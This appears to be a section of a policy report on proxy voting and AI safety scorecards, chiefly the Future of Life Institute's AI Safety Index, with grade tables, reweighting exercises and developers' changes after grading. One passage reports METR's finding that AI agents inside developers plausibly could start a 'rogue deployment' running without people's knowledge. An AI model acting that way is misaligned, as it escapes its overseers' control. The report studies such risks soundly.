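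An AI safety proposal could do better than that, since diversity had become a political liability for American companies by 2026 and ISS opposed every proposal on it. The example still shows that a bad grade does not win votes by itself. Campaigners can use grades to decide where to file, but they then have to persuade fund managers, most of whom want to know how the problem will affect the company's profits.

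### The case against the advisers, and their reply

Critics say that proxy advisers have power without responsibility, because an adviser owns no stake in the companies it judges and loses nothing if its advice makes them poorer. Choi and colleagues think most accounts exaggerate the power of ISS, but they still find it troubling that advisers owe no legal duty of care to the companies' shareholders and face little regulation or competition. Critics also complain that advisers make factual errors, apply the same rules to very different companies, and have conflicts of interest. ISS, for example, advises investors on how to vote and also advises companies on governance.

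ISS has answered that investors agree with it because they share its principles. In a 2012 statement that Malenko and Shen quote, it argued that a correlation between its advice and the votes "does not prove causality". *Proxy Advisory Firms*, a *Journal of Finance* article, summarizes defenders' further argument that institutional investors are sophisticated customers who can ignore bad advice or stop paying for it.

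The first reply is right about correlations, but the cut-off study is evidence against it. Investors' principles do not change abruptly when a company's return slips from just above the industry median to just below it, yet their votes did. Malenko and Shen also found signs that the recommendations were unrelated to large shareholders' own research, which would fit the complaint about uniform rules. The second reply is stronger for a fund that writes its own policy than for one that votes automatically. A fund with a tiny stake in each of thousands of companies gains almost nothing from better votes, so it has little reason to pay for better advice.

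### What is weakening the advisers

In December 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order that told the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and to consider making advisers disclose more about their methods and conflicts. Walsh (2026), in *New Proxy Advisor Developments*, also reports a January speech by Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's division for investment managers. Daly questioned whether managers who routinely follow an adviser's standard recommendations without independent analysis have met their duty to clients. If the SEC adopted that view as a rule, automatic voting would become legally risky. Marchis-Mouren and Campbell (2026) point out in *2026 Proxy Season Preview* that the order changed no voting rules for 2026.

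Several states have gone further. Texas's Senate Bill 2337 imposes extra disclosure duties on proxy advisers. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, and a federal court temporarily blocked it in 2025. More than a dozen other states have considered similar laws, most of which would require advisers to disclose a written financial analysis whenever they recommend a vote against the board. Courts also blocked laws in Indiana and Kansas on free-speech grounds before they were due to take effect in July 2026, and the advisers were still challenging one in Kentucky when Westcott's review appeared in August.

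The injunction against Texas's disclosure law protects only the two firms that sued. As You Sow, one of the most active critics of corporate management, also offers a voting policy to investors. In response to the law, it temporarily revised that policy while the case continued, so that it votes with management on every question at companies based or incorporated in Texas.

The advisers are also changing their products. Glass Lewis plans to end its standard voting policy in 2027 and move clients to policies that reflect their own priorities. ISS now sells research reports without recommendations, alongside its usual advice. Some large clients are leaving. JPMorgan planned to replace outside advisers in 2026 with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI system that analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to its fund managers. Carter and colleagues say Wells Fargo has adopted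 a similar tool.

As of August 2026, Westcott expected the SEC to take up a broader revision of Rule 14a-8 in October, too late to finish before the 2027 meetings. Westcott also expected the agency to stay out of most disputes over excluding shareholder proposals for another season.

These changes would affect anyone hoping to connect AI safety ratings to shareholder votes. Under a standard policy, a campaigner who persuaded one adviser to oppose directors at companies with failing safety grades would reach every fund that votes by that policy. Once clients have their own policies, the campaigner must persuade them one at a time, or whoever writes the instructions for their software. A fund that already worries about AI could more easily vote based on safety grades, because it could put them into its own policy without waiting for ISS or Glass Lewis to agree.

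## AI safety scorecards: how the grades are made and how far they agree

At least five safety scorecards compare AI developers. Most put Anthropic at or near the top, but they disagree about several of its rivals, so a fund that wanted to vote according to safety grades would first have to choose whose grades to use. The scorecards disagree partly because they measure different things and partly because their makers judge similar evidence differently.

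### From 37 indicators to one letter

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. To choose companies for the July 2026 edition, its staff considered the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and which companies were still investing in leading systems. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in Arena's top ten that day, but the institute kept it in for one more edition.

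The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which fall into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, past incidents, military work |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's framework identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible |
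| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very capable AI, monitoring of models used inside the company, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure about models, voluntary agreements, reporting of incidents, positions on regulation |

This edition added indicators on past incidents and military work. Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own publications, supplemented by news reports and outside tests. The institute also emailed each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing.

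Seven volunteer reviewers, most of them academics, read the evidence and graded the companies. Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade for a whole domain, rather than scoring each indicator, and decided how much each indicator should count. Not every reviewer graded every domain. The grading scale describes absolute standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A.

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

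The scorecard's publisher keeps each reviewer's grades secret. This may help reviewers to be frank about companies that employ their former students and fund research in their field, but it also hides how much they disagreed. Three grades of C+ average 2.3, while an A-, a C+ and a D average 2.33. Both results appear as a C+, although an investor should trust the unanimous one more.

These are the grades from the institute's report.

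| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
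| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some press accounts got the order wrong. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

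The companies differ clearly in risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous capabilities and let some outsiders test them too, while the reviewers found almost nothing to assess at most of the companies ranked below Meta. None of the nine companies, including the three leaders, had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful.

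On governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it. The reviewers disagreed about companies with no known policy or scandal, with some finding too little to grade and others giving a little credit because nobody had reported retaliation.

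### Recalculating the scores

A reader can partly reconstruct the overall scores from the letters. Anthropic's calculation is:

**(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55**

The same sum gives 2.10 for OpenAI and 1.95 for Google DeepMind. The published scores are higher, at 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, because the institute rounds down when it assigns a letter. For example, a domain score of 2.6 appears as a C+, which is worth only 2.3. Rounding down also explains why OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, although one sentence in the institute's report calls it a C+. Converting scores to letters loses the most detail at F, which covers every score below 0.7.

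The next table uses the letter grades to test how much the ranking depends on the weights. One column gives current harms half of the total weight, which would suit a reader who cares mainly about how today's products behave. Another leaves current harms out, which would suit a reader who cares mainly about catastrophe. The remaining domains count equally in both columns.

| Developer | Published score | Equal weights | Current harms count for half | Current harms left out |
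|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The top three companies stay in the same order throughout. In all six domains, Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's are at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's are at least as high as everyone else's. The institute reports that OpenAI leads on risk assessment, but by a margin too small to show in the letter grades. That lead would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic overall only if risk assessment counted for more than half of the total.

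The order below them is much less stable. When current harms count for half, Meta drops from fourth to sixth, behind Alibaba and Z.ai, and xAI drops below DeepSeek. When current harms don't count, xAI rises from seventh to fifth. Alibaba and Z.ai, whose exact scores differ by only 0.01, change places when letter grades replace those scores.

The finding that no company scored above a C+ also depends on which domains the institute grades. The highest grade for existential safety was a D+. Without that domain, Anthropic's overall score would be about 2.9, a B-.

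A single reviewer can also change a company's letter grade. If one of a domain's five reviewers raises a company from a C to a B, the domain score rises by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI went from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. That change is too small to be informative to an investor, but the gap between Google DeepMind's 2.01 and Meta's 1.32 is large enough to be meaningful.

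### Other ways to grade a developer

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, grades only the text of each company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to twelve companies' frameworks. One criterion is whether the company has stated the largest risk it is willing to accept. A framework can score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers made the initial assessments and two more checked them all.

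Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most could improve a great deal without inventing new provisions. SaferAI also published the reasoning behind all 780 individual scores, so companies can see exactly where they lost points, which they can't do with the Future of Life Institute's secret grades. The scores in the paper predate both the new framework that Anthropic released in February 2026 and SaferAI's latest update, which the institute's report dates to July 2026.

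Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much developers disclose rather than how safely they behave. Its 100 indicators cover matters such as training data, model size and how people use the model. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest, possibly because business customers ask for this information.

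AI Lab Watch is a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Its current scorecard dates from May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute says it was last updated that September. The scorecard covers many practices besides written frameworks. Stein-Perlman (2025) introduced it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and regarded the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute.

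A percentage score is only meaningful when compared with others from the same scorecard. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%. *AI Safety Policies*, an earlier Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence comparison of what companies had told a government about their practices, gave it 82%. The two bodies used different standards, so the lower score doesn't mean that Anthropic became less than half as safe.

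The remaining scorecard measures how far companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. Sixteen companies made eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and research into social risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 54%.

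The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Weak security may not explain all the zeros, because some of the eleven largely don't develop their own models, and others may have good reason not to describe their defenses in public.

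### How far the rankings agree

SaferAI's paper and the AI Safety Index have five companies in common. The ranks in this table count only those five.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 2.01 (3rd) |
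| Meta | 1.10 (5th) | 21% (3rd) | 1.32 (4th) |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 16% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 if the order is identical to −1 if it is reversed. The usual formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. SaferAI's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with the index of the same month and 0.9 with the index of July 2026.

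With only five companies, correlations this high can arise by chance. Two random rankings would correlate at 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time, and at 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time. The correlation rose by 0.2 between the two editions only because Meta and xAI, which had been 0.07 points apart, swapped places.

ESG raters have the same problem on a larger scale. The economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon divided the raters' disagreement into three parts. Raters may include different topics (scope), judge the same topic by different evidence (measurement), or give the topics different importance (weights). All three also cause disagreement among the AI scorecards, but the scorecards share too few companies for anyone to calculate how much each contributes.

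Much of the disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind comes from differences in what the scorecards cover. SaferAI rated Meta one point higher because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios and monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording that lets the company decide later. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at conduct outside the framework, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, as Stelling and colleagues report. SaferAI's rating is more useful to an investor who wants to know what a company has promised, while a broader scorecard is more useful to one who wants to know about its research and testing.

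Rankings on the Transparency Index differ even more from those on the other scorecards. In December 2025, xAI ranked above both DeepSeek and Alibaba on the AI Safety Index but below both on the Transparency Index, where it scored 14, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Of the six companies that Stanford CRFM has scored on the Transparency Index since 2023, Anthropic ranked second and OpenAI ranked in the bottom two, although OpenAI ranked second on the AI Safety Index and first on the White House commitments.

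Differences in measurement are harder to isolate. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, but its own reviewers assign the grades. They raised Anthropic from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development unilaterally with a weaker one that depends on what competitors do, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found Anthropic's new framework the most detailed among the nine companies. Apparently enough of them gave the detail more weight than the weaker promise to raise the grade. A reader who saw only the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

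The scorecards share some sources and researchers, so an error or blind spot in one can easily pass into another, and their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation. The institute uses both SaferAI's indicators and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Two of the researchers who scored the White House commitments, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the Transparency Index.

The scorecards' makers also have ties to the companies they grade, although the companies don't pay for the grades. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework and then ranked it third of twelve. SaferAI disclosed this, and its published reasoning lets others check the score. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the scores were final before he started and that Bommasani independently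 reviewed his contributions. Such ties will probably keep appearing, because AI developers often want to hire the people who can judge their safety work.

Changes in scoring methods also make it risky to compare a company's scores over time. The average on the Transparency Index fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but its makers had also replaced some indicators and made others harder to meet. Meta's rating from SaferAI rose from 14% to 22% in a year, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). SaferAI counted all of a company's public documents in its first edition but later assessed only frameworks. These revisions account for some of the apparent change in both cases.

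### Grading what companies choose to publish

The most serious objection to all five scorecards is that they mostly grade documents, so a company may get a low grade because it discloses little rather than because its practices are bad. The Future of Life Institute concedes this, and also that it has to assume official reports are true. Although a stolen model could undo every other precaution on the list, the institute doesn't grade how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely reveal this.

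A high grade can also mislead because a company that promises a lot may not keep its promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which said in its framework that it would share its evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI's criteria also check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold were so high that no model would cross it in time.

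One argument for grading documents is that outsiders can hold a company only to promises they can read. Wang and colleagues add that it is fairer to rely on what companies publish than on leaks and press reports, because each company then controls its own score. But this rule can miss misconduct, which the public often learns about through leaks and press reports. The Future of Life Institute uses investigative journalism for this reason.

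Inside access would be better, where a company allows it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organization that tests AI models, their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they use them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. No scorecard based on published documents could have established that. But METR needed the companies' consent, and a company that refuses to answer a questionnaire is unlikely to hand over its internal models, so scorecards remain useful for the developers that cooperate least.

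### Marks for cooperating with the rater

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the Future of Life Institute itself. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether the company endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

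The marks for answering the survey could decide a close case. Answering is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if the indicators in that domain count equally, it is worth a sixtieth of the total, or about 0.07 points on a four-point scale. xAI did not answer and missed a D- by 0.05 points. Full credit for answering could therefore have lifted it out of the failing group, depending on the reviewers' weights, which are also secret.

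The survey is fairly easy to defend because it asks about things outsiders need to know, such as whether outside testers have financial ties to the company, and the institute publishes the full answers. A company that answers has disclosed something, whoever asked the question. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that there had been little or no interest in taking part at first, and that the replies from more than half the companies showed "that they care". The companies may also have replied because they have learned what raises their grades.

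The statement is harder to defend as an indicator. A developer might run excellent tests and still think that a ban is unworkable or would leave the field to worse developers. Investors can learn a developer's position on policy from whether it signs, but very little about its safety practices. The institute could drop this indicator and lose almost no information, and its critics would have one less reason to call the index a campaign document.

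Critics could still object to the choice of reviewers. Axios points out that several are prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute says openly that it wants to create reputational pressure for higher standards. A panel of people who consider catastrophe unlikely would probably give higher grades, especially on existential safety. It might not change the order at the top, because the leading companies do better in almost every domain that such a panel might favor. If the institute published the individual grades without the reviewers' names, readers could check whether a few severe reviewers were pulling the scores down.

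### Mistral's complaint about open models

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models like its own, whose weights anyone can download. The company argued that businesses using these models decide how to adapt and deploy them, and can build in the safety controls their situation requires. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on that power because outsiders can examine them.

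The complaint has some basis. One indicator is whether a company prevents customers from disabling a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new examples). A company can enforce this on its own servers, but hardly at all once people have the weights on their own computers. Watermarks, which make a model's output detectable, are also easier to remove when the user controls the software. The four companies without a published safety framework all release open models, and all are among the bottom five.

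But the two indicators that most disadvantage open models can't explain Mistral's grade. They are two of the nine indicators under current harms, and make up about 4% of the total score if all nine count equally. Full marks on both would add at most 0.15 points to Mistral's 0.33, and Mistral would still fail. The three Chinese companies also release open models, and all scored higher than Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba also scored higher than Meta on current harms.

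Mistral's other failing grades have little to do with openness, because a company with open models can still write a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a questionnaire. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. Mistral still had none when the institute graded it in 2026.

Openness can help a company on other scorecards. On the Transparency Index, the five developers of open models scored higher on average than the eight others in every domain. But Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, the largest drop among companies scored in both years, so it can't easily present itself as the transparent alternative.

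If open models are more dangerous, a lower grade would be accurate. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models fared worst. This is a better reply to Mistral than any count of policy documents, because it concerns behavior. Mistral could answer that a business would add its own controls before using the model. That may be true of a bank, but someone who downloads a model to commit a crime will not add any, and the developer can't take back a model that has been downloaded.

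### Untested against accidents

None of the five scorecards has shown that companies with bad grades go on to have more or worse accidents. Researchers have tested KLD's environmental ratings this way, but without a similar test, the safety grades are informed opinions about which practices should matter.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. An insurer would face the same difficulty. It could charge an F company more only by guessing how much more often such companies cause claims.

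MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a database of reported AI incidents, which language models sort by type and severity. Its makers caution that the models sometimes invent details and tend to give many incidents similar scores.

Counting incidents would not be enough, in any case. Suppose one developer has 900 million users and 90 reported incidents in a year, and another has 30 million users and nine. The larger developer looks ten times worse, but the smaller one has three times as many per user. Journalists also cover famous companies more closely.

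A fair test must also use only incidents that happened after the grading. The Future of Life Institute now counts past incidents under current harms, so its grades will partly match those incidents by construction. Using only incidents after 3 June 2026 would avoid this problem for the July edition, though nine companies are still too few for a strong test.

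## Before and after: what developers did once graded

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* graded six companies in December 2024. The institute has since published three more editions covering the same six, so readers can check whether the companies changed their practices after being graded.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
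| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | — | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
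| Alibaba Cloud | — | — | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | — | — | — | 0.33 (F) |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The average score of the six original companies rose overall from 1.25 to 1.63. Most of the increase came between the first two editions, and the average fell between the last two. The institute changed what it measured and who did the grading, which may explain some of this pattern. Companies may also have improved after their first bad grades and then stopped.

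### When a grade moves and conduct doesn't

The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then to 35 and 37. Anthropic's score rose by 0.51 between the first two editions, and about two-thirds of that came from the transparency and communication domain, where its score went from 1.63 to 3.7. Between those editions, the institute removed Stanford's transparency index from that domain, moved lobbying to another, and added indicators on whether companies publish the instructions that steer their models. Anthropic may have become more open in those seven months, but nobody can tell how much of the rise came from that and how much from the changes to the indicators.

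The index included an indicator on military work in its first edition, left it out of the next two and restored it in July 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models. For part of that time, the index had no indicator that tracked these changes.

The reviewers changed too, and only four people graded companies in all four editions. Replacing one reviewer with a harsher one can lower a company's score even if the company has changed nothing.

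DeepSeek's scores are the clearest warning against treating a change in score as a change in conduct. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, and in none of those editions had the company answered the survey or published a safety framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which gave DeepSeek the highest of the three scores, credits the company's employees with speaking more openly about the risks of advanced AI. But two new reviewers also joined the panel for that edition, and the institute began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules after conceding that its earlier method was rather Western-centric. A score can apparently move by half a point with little visible change in conduct, and most of the changes in the table are smaller than that.

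It is therefore safer to look at specific things that companies did than at their scores.

### More companies answer the survey

In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu answered the institute's questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Meta in July 2026.

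OpenAI may have changed its mind because the survey shrank from 85 questions to 34. That can't explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed theirs, because the questions in December 2025 were the same ones they had left unanswered in July, and they had 18 days to reply instead of 20.

The grades are a plausible reason that companies answered the institute's survey. The institute deducted one grade step from companies that ignored the first survey and has listed participation as an indicator ever since. Not answering also looks worse once several rivals have answered. But by late 2025 companies were preparing similar information for regulators in Europe and California, which made the survey less work to answer.

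xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, answered the survey for the company in 2024, and some of his answers were not reassuring. Asked whether any internal body reviewed decisions to release models, he wrote "Not E's style", presumably meaning Elon Musk. He said that in place of an internal audit team, he went to "various random meetings to see what's happening". In that edition, xAI got the highest score of the six companies for transparency and communication, and zero for risk assessment. Hendrycks also wrote that the company would write up whistleblower protections soon. Eighteen months later, it had not published a policy and had stopped answering the survey.

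DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have never answered. A bad grade has little effect on a company that doesn't care what readers of the institute's index think, and these three may have few customers or investors who read it.

### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the news site Vox revealed in May 2024 that the company made departing staff sign agreements never to criticize it. The agreements also forbade staff to disclose the agreements' existence, and were linked to shares worth millions of dollars that the staff had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, the company dropped the agreements, and former employees complained to the SEC.

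By July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the seven graded companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) says OpenAI did so only after media reports about the agreements. Those reports came out seven months before the institute first graded any company. The index's first edition had an indicator on whistleblowers and may have added some pressure, but the press coverage is enough to explain the decision to publish.

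The developers' later actions are better evidence of influence. In July 2025 the institute cited OpenAI's policy as the standard and told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to match it. A year later, Anthropic had published its policy, Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed only some details of theirs, and xAI had done neither.

Anthropic followed the institute's request closely. It described its whistleblowing policy in the survey for the December 2025 edition, promised to publish a version soon, and had done so by the next edition. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI systems, also protects whistleblowers, so Anthropic's lawyers were probably working on the subject anyway. But a company can protect its staff without putting the policy on its website, which is what the institute had asked for.

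A published policy may not change how managers treat people who complain. In July 2026, the reviewers still thought that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match the companies' policies.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, but it would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10. xAI and Z.ai, which had been slightly ahead of it, fell to 0.65 and 0.88.

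Meta's score rose by 0.22 points. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute had advised Meta to complete its survey, run broader and more rigorous risk assessments, and strengthen its internal governance. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Meta had since answered the survey, run more internal and external tests, and published a more detailed safety framework. Judging by the letter grades, the information-sharing domain, which includes the survey, added about 0.10 points to Meta's overall score, and the framework domain added about 0.07. Meta's grade for current harms fell from a D+ to a D-, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

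Meta soon did several of the things the institute had asked for. The grades may have influenced Meta, but it may also have been preparing for new laws. The institute itself notes that Meta and four other companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

xAI went the other way after a promising start. In July 2025 the institute told it to strengthen a draft safety framework, and by December it had published a finished one with numerical thresholds. Then its score nearly halved. Reviewers in July 2026 found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, saw "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, and cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children. By the letters, though, its largest losses were in governance and information sharing, because it already had an F for current harms.

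xAI's parent, SpaceX, listed in June 2026, two months after the institute sent out its survey. Lawyers preparing a share sale often restrict what a company says, which might explain the missing answers. It wouldn't explain the rest of the decline.

Max Tegmark claims that the survey affects discussions inside the companies, but he heads the organization whose influence is in question. An internal document linking a change in practice to a grade would be much stronger evidence. A company's public statement would be somewhat weaker than such a document, because the company has reason to flatter a critic who will grade it again in six months.

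### The pledges to pause

Four companies weakened their most demanding safety promises while the institute was grading them, which is the clearest evidence against the index. A pledge to pause commits a developer to stop training or releasing a model if it becomes too dangerous for the available safeguards. The left column below lists the pledges from the 2024 edition, and the right column shows how the reviewers described them in July 2026. The companies might describe the changes differently.

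| Developer | Pledge in December 2024 | Pledge by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restrict or withdraw a model, and limit training of stronger ones, if the required safeguards are not ready | Consider a pause, depending on what competitors do |
| OpenAI | Release no model above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing any above "high" | Requirements may change in response to competitors |
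| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold, or add other precautions | In effect void |
| Meta | No framework yet, but a promise at the Seoul summit to set conditions for pausing | Weaker than before |

The fullest example is the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. In the first version in the table, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic pauses depends partly on other companies, but its grade for safety frameworks still rose.

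Even harsh reviewers could not have lowered Anthropic's score much for the change. Frameworks are one of six domains, so losing a full letter grade there would have cut its overall score by 0.17, to 2.49. Anthropic would still have had a C+ and come first. It would have needed an F in frameworks to fall behind OpenAI through that domain alone. A developer that pledges to pause could lose months of sales and its lead over competitors, which would matter much more to it than a sixth of a point on a scorecard.

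The pledges were also weaker in 2024 than they may look now. Google DeepMind had always allowed itself to add precautions instead of pausing. Reviewers complained in the first two editions that no company had properly specified when it would stop, and it is harder to hold a company to a pledge without a clear trigger.

Anthropic and OpenAI could reply that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. Both announced in 2026 that they support having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such offer depends on well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify, and that none of the companies has promised to go first. The argument against pausing alone may be sincere and even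 correct, but it still means that competition affected these policies more than the grades did.

The companies might have weakened their pledges sooner or further if nobody had been grading them, and nothing in the four editions rules that out. But the index's supporters can't count that possibility as a success, because they could make the same argument whatever the companies did.

### The grade or the law?

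Only some of the practices the institute grades are also legal or quasi-legal duties, which offers a rough way to separate the influence of grades from that of law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, also calls for one. But the institute says that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address a strategy for existential risk, which it grades in a separate domain.

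If the grades were the main cause of the changes, companies should have improved in both domains. These are the averages for the six original companies, calculated from their letter grades.

| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 0.45 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Existential safety | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

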